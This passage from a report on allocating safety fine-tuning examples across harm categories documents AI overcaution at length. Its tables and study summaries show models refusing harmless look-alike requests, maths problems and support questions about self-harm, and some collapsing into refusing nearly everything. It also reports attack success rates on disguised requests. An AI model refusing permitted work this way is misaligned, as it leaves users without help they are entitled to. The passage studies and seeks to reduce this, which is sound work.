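A developer can instead choose examples by their content or by their effect on the model. *SPARD* (2026), a defence against harmful fine-tuning data, selects safe examples for relevance and diversity, and in one comparison attack success was 6.4% lower than with random selection. *DataRx* (2026) ranks safety examples partly by what is missing from the model's own answers. With 100 examples chosen from BeaverTails, attack success on Mistral was 40.2%, compared with 45.4% for a ranking that ignored those answers. Neither comparison included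 an even split, so they don't show which approach is better. Methods based on similarity also involve choices, because two requests can have similar wording but very different consequences.

A more basic objection is that an even split gives too many examples to minor harms. BeaverTails has a category for animal abuse and another for terrorism and organised crime, and an even split would give both the same number of examples. Suppose a developer has 100 dialogues in each of the 14 categories and considers four of the categories minor. Cutting 50 dialogues from each of those four would make room for 20 more in each of the other ten.

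If failure rates fall with the square root of the number of dialogues, the rates in the ten major categories would drop by about 9%, while those in the four minor ones would rise by about 41%. If all the rates started equal, moving the dialogues would reduce expected harm only if each major category had at least 1.9 times the weight (frequency times severity) of each minor one. That is a small difference, so a developer who is confident that terrorism deserves five times the weight of animal abuse has good reason to move some dialogues.

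An even split is easier to defend when the developer isn't confident in its estimates of how common or severe each harm is. It may be far from the best allocation, but a bad estimate can't leave a listed category with almost no examples, as it can under prevalence or severity weighting. An even split also makes sense when the developer wants to minimise the worst category's failure rate and the categories are equally hard to learn.

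Harm categories usually aren't equally hard for models. Xie and colleagues tested more than 50 models and found that all but a handful refused most requests related to harassment, while only one, Gemini 1.5 Flash, consistently refused requests for legal advice. Giving both categories the same number of dialogues would add harassment training that most models don't need. For legal advice, the developer would first have to decide whether models should refuse.

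An even first round of training can still help a developer find such differences. Kumar and colleagues' uneven training set made it hard to tell whether a category was difficult or just short of examples. If every category starts with the same number of distinct dialogues, a higher failure rate in one can't be due to having fewer dialogues, so the developer can look for other causes before deciding where to add more.

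## Correcting the split from measured errors

Prevalence weighting, severity weighting and uniform allocation all fix the split before training. A developer can instead treat the first split as a guess and correct it:

1. Train the model on a first split. An even one is a reasonable start, since Pham and colleagues found it slightly better than a random sample.
2. Measure the harmful response rate and over-refusal in each category.
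3. Add refusals where the model answers too many harmful requests, and contrast examples where it declines too many harmless ones.
4. Retrain from the same starting model.
5. Test on prompts that played no part in steps 2 and 3, and repeat if necessary.

The measured errors already reflect how hard each category is and how much it gained from the other categories' examples, so the developer doesn't need a response curve or a transfer table. Those errors can differ a lot between categories. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) found in *Risk Under Pressure* that a safety-trained version of Qwen3-4B resisted attacks better than the original in some harm categories but not in others. They suspect uneven training data is the cause but didn't test this.

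The procedure suits fine-tuning, where a developer can train the model several times. A developer would not repeat a full pretraining run to correct errors in one category, such as fraud. For dialogues mixed into pretraining, the developer would have to run the correction rounds on a small model and hope that the corrections carry over to the full-size one.

### One round of correction

Suppose a developer can use 1,000 training examples and uses 800 in the first round, with 150 refusals and 50 contrast examples in each of four categories. The developer tests the model on 300 harmful and 300 harmless requests per category, adds the remaining 200 examples, retrains, and tests again on new requests. All the numbers are invented.

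| Harm category | Refusals | Contrast examples | Harmful response rate | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 150 | 50 | 2% → 2% | 8% → 9% |
| Fraud | 150 → 250 | 50 | 12% → 5% | 9% → 13% |
| Self-harm | 150 | 50 → 150 | 3% → 5% | 31% → 14% |
| Weapons | 150 | 50 | 2% → 2% | 10% → 9% |

After the first round, the model helps with too much fraud, so fraud gets 100 more refusal examples. On self-harm, the model rarely gives an unsafe answer but refuses nearly a third of harmless requests, such as how to support a friend who has just left hospital after a suicide attempt. More refusal examples would make it refuse even more of these, so self-harm gets 100 contrast examples instead. A developer who measured only the harmful response rate would probably have used all 200 examples for fraud.

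The developer should read the failures before writing new examples. If 25 of the 36 unsafe fraud answers are about fake invoices, most of the new fraud refusals should be too.

Both corrections worked, and the improvements are too large to be chance. Unsafe answers on self-harm rose from 9 to 15 out of 300, and needless refusals on fraud rose from 27 to 39, but either side effect could be noise. A developer who cares about a two-percentage-point rise in unsafe answers on self-harm would need a larger test to find out whether it is real.

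Even if the correction did lead to more unsafe answers, it may still have been worthwhile. Suppose users send 50 harmless requests about self-harm for every harmful one. For every 100 harmful requests, the corrected model would then give two more unsafe answers and 850 fewer needless refusals. The developer can measure that ratio but still has to decide whether to accept it.

Some categories have a high error rate that extra examples barely change. If a category hasn't improved after two rounds of additions, the problem is more likely to be an unclear policy or bad examples than too few examples.

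### How refusals spread to harmless requests

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, describe a harmful request for help making a fake testimonial video. The request also contains harmless wording, such as "create a video" and "can you help me", which the researchers call refusal triggers. Because training pairs the whole request with a refusal, the model can learn to refuse the harmless parts as well.

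To test the idea, they had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from each harmful training request and keep the rest. A request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request to get documents out of one legally. Before safety training, a version of Llama 3 without built-in refusals declined 4% of these cleaned-up requests. After training on refusals alone, it declined all of them. When ordinary helpful examples carried 80% of the weight in the loss, it declined 71%.

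Refusals became less common as the wording moved further from the training data. GPT-4o rewrote the cleaned-up requests three times, dropping more of the original details each time, and the refusal rate fell from 71% to 45% for the loosest version. In another model's internal representations, the ordinary requests it refused were also more similar to the triggers than the requests it answered.

To fix this, Xue and colleagues paired the cleaned-up requests with helpful answers and trained on them alongside the refusals. They compared 248 of these examples with about 22,000 general instructions from the Alpaca dataset. The table gives results for Llama 3, with refusals detected by keywords.

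| Measure | Before safety training | Refusals + 22,000 general examples | Refusals + 248 matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses harmless look-alikes (OR-Bench Hard) | 17% | 100% | 59% |
| Refuses everyday requests (Koala) | 5% | 57% | 21% |
| Refuses school maths problems (GSM8K) | 0% | 96% | 1% |
| Fails to refuse harmful requests (SORRY-Bench) | 86% | 1% | 8% |

The matched examples reduced over-refusal far more than about 90 times as many general ones, but didn't eliminate it. Xue and colleagues write that their method brings refusals below the original model's level, but their results for this model show more refusals than before on all five harmless tests. The comparison may also overstate the method's benefit, because the model trained on 22,000 ordinary instructions was unusually bad, refusing 96% of school maths problems. Bianchi and colleagues mixed refusals with a similar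 number of instructions and got useful models.

The matched examples also weakened refusals of harmful requests, by an amount that depended on the training method. With reinforcement learning, the model failed to refuse 25% of SORRY-Bench requests when trained on matched examples and 8% when trained on general ones. With supervised training, replacing the matched examples with the least closely matched rewrites cut failures on SORRY-Bench from 8% to 4% but raised refusals of everyday requests from 21% to 60%.

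A developer correcting one category can make contrast examples from specific refusals. After adding 100 fraud refusals, for example, the developer can remove the harmful intent from the same 100 requests and otherwise keep their wording. These contrast examples count toward the example budget, though, and someone has to check that no harmful intent remains.

### Changing the answers first

Before making room for contrast examples in the training set, a developer can try rewriting the refusals already there. Kim and Kim trained models on the same 256 harmful requests, with responses that kept the stock refusal sentence, the rationale explaining it, or both. The table shows how often the models answered harmless requests from XSTest and harmful ones from MaliciousInstruct.

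| Training answers | Llama, harmless | Llama, harmful | Mistral, harmless | Mistral, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock sentence and rationale | 39% | 2% | 49% | 0% |
| Stock sentence only | 48% | 2% | 56% | 1% |
| Rationale only | 71% | 6% | 75% | 6% |
| Rationale that names the request | 80% | 5% | 83% | 8% |

Removing the stock sentence improved responses to harmless requests more than many developers would expect from a change that adds no examples. Naming the activity in the rationale ("counterfeiting money is illegal") instead of referring to "this kind of behavior" improved them further.

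The researchers describe safety as comparable, which is fair for most of their tests. On four sets that include attack-style prompts, Llama models trained on rationales alone complied 20% of the time on average, compared with 21% for those trained on the full answers. But on MaliciousInstruct, compliance rose by several points in both models, and a developer working on a severe harm might not accept that increase.

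The problem seems to be the repeated opening as much as the refusal itself. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" before every rationale, Llama's compliance with XSTest's harmless requests fell from 71% to 44%. Using 15 different refusal sentences instead of one raised compliance from 39% to 55%, still well below the 71% for rationales alone.

The advantage of rationales held as the training set grew. Kim and Kim trained four models on 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 safety examples, and at every size the rationale-only version answered more harmless requests on both XSTest and OKTest than the versions with the stock sentence alone or the full answer. The order of those two was less consistent: in Llama, the stock sentence alone did better than the full answer at 256 examples but worse at every larger size.

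A developer who rewrites only the self-harm refusals may still find some over-refusal caused by stock sentences in other categories. In Kim and Kim's keyword experiment, compliance with harmless questions about each keyword was lowest when the refusals for that keyword kept the stock sentence. But compliance with questions about money fell sharply whichever keyword's refusals kept it.

### Refusals need helpful answers beside them

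If a developer keeps adding refusals without helpful examples, the model can end up refusing nearly everything. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* describes five models trained on refusals alone and tested on 1,254 harmful and 10,823 harmless Arabic prompts. Three were refusing more than 80% of the harmless prompts within ten training steps, and the other two did so within 30.

Mixing in helpful examples prevented the collapse. Models trained on their best mixtures refused about 90–93% of harmful prompts and 14–23% of harmless ones. For four of the five models, the best mixture was 5% refusals and 95% helpful examples. Fanar, an Arabic-focused model, needed 20% refusals because it refused only 79% of harmful prompts when trained with 5%.

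The mixtures improved on refusal-only training but not always on the original models. Both Qwen models and Llama refused about twice as many harmless prompts after training as before. Raising the required refusal rate for harmful prompts from 90% to 95% added 8–23 percentage points of over-refusal in the models that could reach it. Fanar couldn't reach 95% with any mixture the researchers tried.

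The researchers recommend a procedure much like the one above: measure both rates, set a target, try changes and keep only those that help, then check the result with new training runs. They apply it to the model as a whole. It extends naturally to individual categories, but each would need its own target, because a 90% refusal rate that is reasonable for insults would be far too low for weapons.

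### Training on the prompts a model fails

A developer can also use measured errors to select individual prompts. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* scored candidate prompts by how often a model answered them harmfully over repeated attempts. The researchers discarded prompts that the model always or never answered harmfully, and trained it on its own safe answers to the rest.

Measuring the model's errors first avoided many wasted training examples. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model never failed on 2,607 of 5,000 attack-style prompts, even when each was tried 64 times. Examples drawn at random would mostly have taught it to refuse things it already refused.

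The researchers then compared the hardest half of the remaining prompts with a random half. In both cases they mixed in an equal number of harmless prompts phrased like attacks. The table shows results on held-out prompts from the same source.

| Model | Training prompts | Attack success | Refuses harmless prompts phrased like attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | Before training | 11.5% | 22.4% |
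| | Hardest half | 5.1% | 49.0% |
| | Random half | 7.9% | 30.0% |
| Llama, 3 billion parameters | Before training | 20.1% | 14.3% |
| | Hardest half | 3.4% | 66.2% |
| | Random half | 6.8% | 52.4% |

Training on the hardest prompts made both models safer than training on random ones, but also much more likely to refuse harmless prompts. When the training data included no harmless examples, choosing the hardest half made little difference to safety, because attack success was already between 1% and 3% either way.

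A developer who gives the most examples to the categories where the model fails most should therefore expect over-refusal to grow in those categories, and should plan contrast examples for them too. The study doesn't report which harms the hardest prompts covered. Selecting by failure rate would shift the mix towards the categories the model handles worst, and the total alone wouldn't show this.

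### Over-refusal by category in current tests

The second step of the procedure needs an over-refusal rate for each category, and published tests rarely give one. OR-Bench sorts its 80,000 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones into ten categories, but studies usually report a single overall rate. *UpSafe°C* (2025) sampled 1,000 harmless prompts evenly across the categories of another set, MORBench, and found that safety fine-tuning raised full refusals from 2.9% to 12.2%. The pooled result doesn't show whether the increase was spread across every category or concentrated in two.

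*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* breaks its results down by category, but it reports how helpful the model's safe answers were, not the share of harmless requests the model declined.

*RefusalBench* (2026) covers a single field, biology, in more depth. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 92% of its harmless research prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 42%. Changing the prompts' framing raised Sonnet's rate to as much as 62%. These rates come from 12 prompts asked five times each. The published 95% interval for Sonnet's 42% is 30–54%, which treats the 60 answers as independent. If a model mostly gives the same verdict each time it sees a prompt, 12 is the better sample size and the interval is more like 19–68%.

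A pooled rate can hide large differences between topics. In Kim and Kim's keyword experiment, for example, the Llama model trained only on rationales answered far more of the harmless questions about shooting than of those about money.

A developer will probably have to build the harmless half of the test. JailbreakBench is a good model because it pairs harmful requests with harmless ones on the same subjects, but it has only about ten harmless requests per category. Refusals of harmful prompts can't replace the missing data. *Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) counts how many of its models' safe answers to risky Chinese prompts contain refusal phrases, but warns that this doesn't measure over-refusal because its set has no harmless prompts.

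### How measured errors mislead

Categories in common tests are small. According to *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), HarmBench has 100 copyright items but only 25 for harassment and 22 for general harm. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* has 10 to 25 prompts per category. Samples this small leave wide confidence bounds on each category's error rate, and the category that measures worst may do so partly by chance.

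Suppose ten categories all have a true harmful response rate of 10%, and the developer tests each on 25 prompts. On average, the worst-looking category will show about five failures, or 20%. The developer adds refusal examples there, retests on fresh prompts and sees the rate drop to around 10%, as it would have without any new examples. The developer can guard against this by retesting the worst categories on fresh prompts before adding anything.

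The type of test prompt matters as well as the number. The four models that Yang and colleagues tested gave unsafe answers to 1–3% of plain requests and 12–30% of the same requests in disguised form. A developer who tested only plain requests would find little to correct.

Automatic judges add their own errors, which vary by harm category. Yang and colleagues compared seven judges on answers to the disguised requests and found that reliability varied between types of harm. No judge was best at both catching unsafe answers and passing safe ones, and some disguises made all seven miss unsafe answers. The study's reference labels came mostly from other language models, with experts checking a sample, so these comparisons are approximate.

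If a judge raises more false alarms in some categories than in others, training examples can go to the wrong category. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 5% of requests in each of two categories, and the judge catches 90% of them. If the judge also flags 1% of safe answers in one category and 8% in the other, the measured rates will be about 5% and 12%. The second category will then get extra refusal examples it doesn't need. The extra training may even appear to work, because the judge finds less to flag in curt refusals than in careful, helpful answers.

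Counting refusals instead of judging harm doesn't solve this. In the Arabic study, people read 44 answers that didn't effectively refuse harmful prompts and found that only 25 were harmful. The rest were partial refusals, confused replies or safe redirections. The study's refusal judge was also less accurate on Arabic written in Latin letters (77.5%) than on other forms (87.5–95%). The practical answer is to have people read some flagged and some unflagged answers in every category, and correct each category's rate separately.

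Repeated rounds of correction also fit the training set to the test. If a developer reads the failed prompts, writes dialogues about them and tests on the same prompts again, the failure rate will fall whether or not the model has learned anything general. Choosing between finished models by their test scores also makes the winner's score less reliable. Fanar's best mixture scored exactly 90%, the target, when the Arabic researchers selected it, but averaged 89.95% over three training runs. The drop was small because the test had more than 1,000 harmful prompts, and it would be larger with 25.

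The worked example uses 2,400 prompts per test, so fresh prompts for three rounds and a final check would total 9,600. A developer who can't produce that many could reuse one set to find problems and hold back another for the final check.

Finally, a failure rate doesn't measure how harmful the failures are. A developer who always adds examples where the rate is highest is pursuing the worst-category objective, even if unintentionally. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* has the same limitation, because it ranks prompts by how often they succeed and leaves severity to future work.

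A developer who wants to reduce expected harm can multiply each category's harmful response rate by its frequency and severity. In the report's opening example, which uses invented values, fraud makes up 35% of harmful requests and has a severity of 4, while self-harm makes up 14% and has a severity of 15. Before the correction, fraud contributed 0.17 to expected harm and self-harm 0.06, so it was right to add the new refusal examples to fraud. After the correction, both categories have a harmful response rate of 5%, but self-harm contributes 0.105 and fraud 0.07. The next refusal examples should therefore go to self-harm, and the developer should check that they don't bring back the needless refusals that the contrast examples removed.
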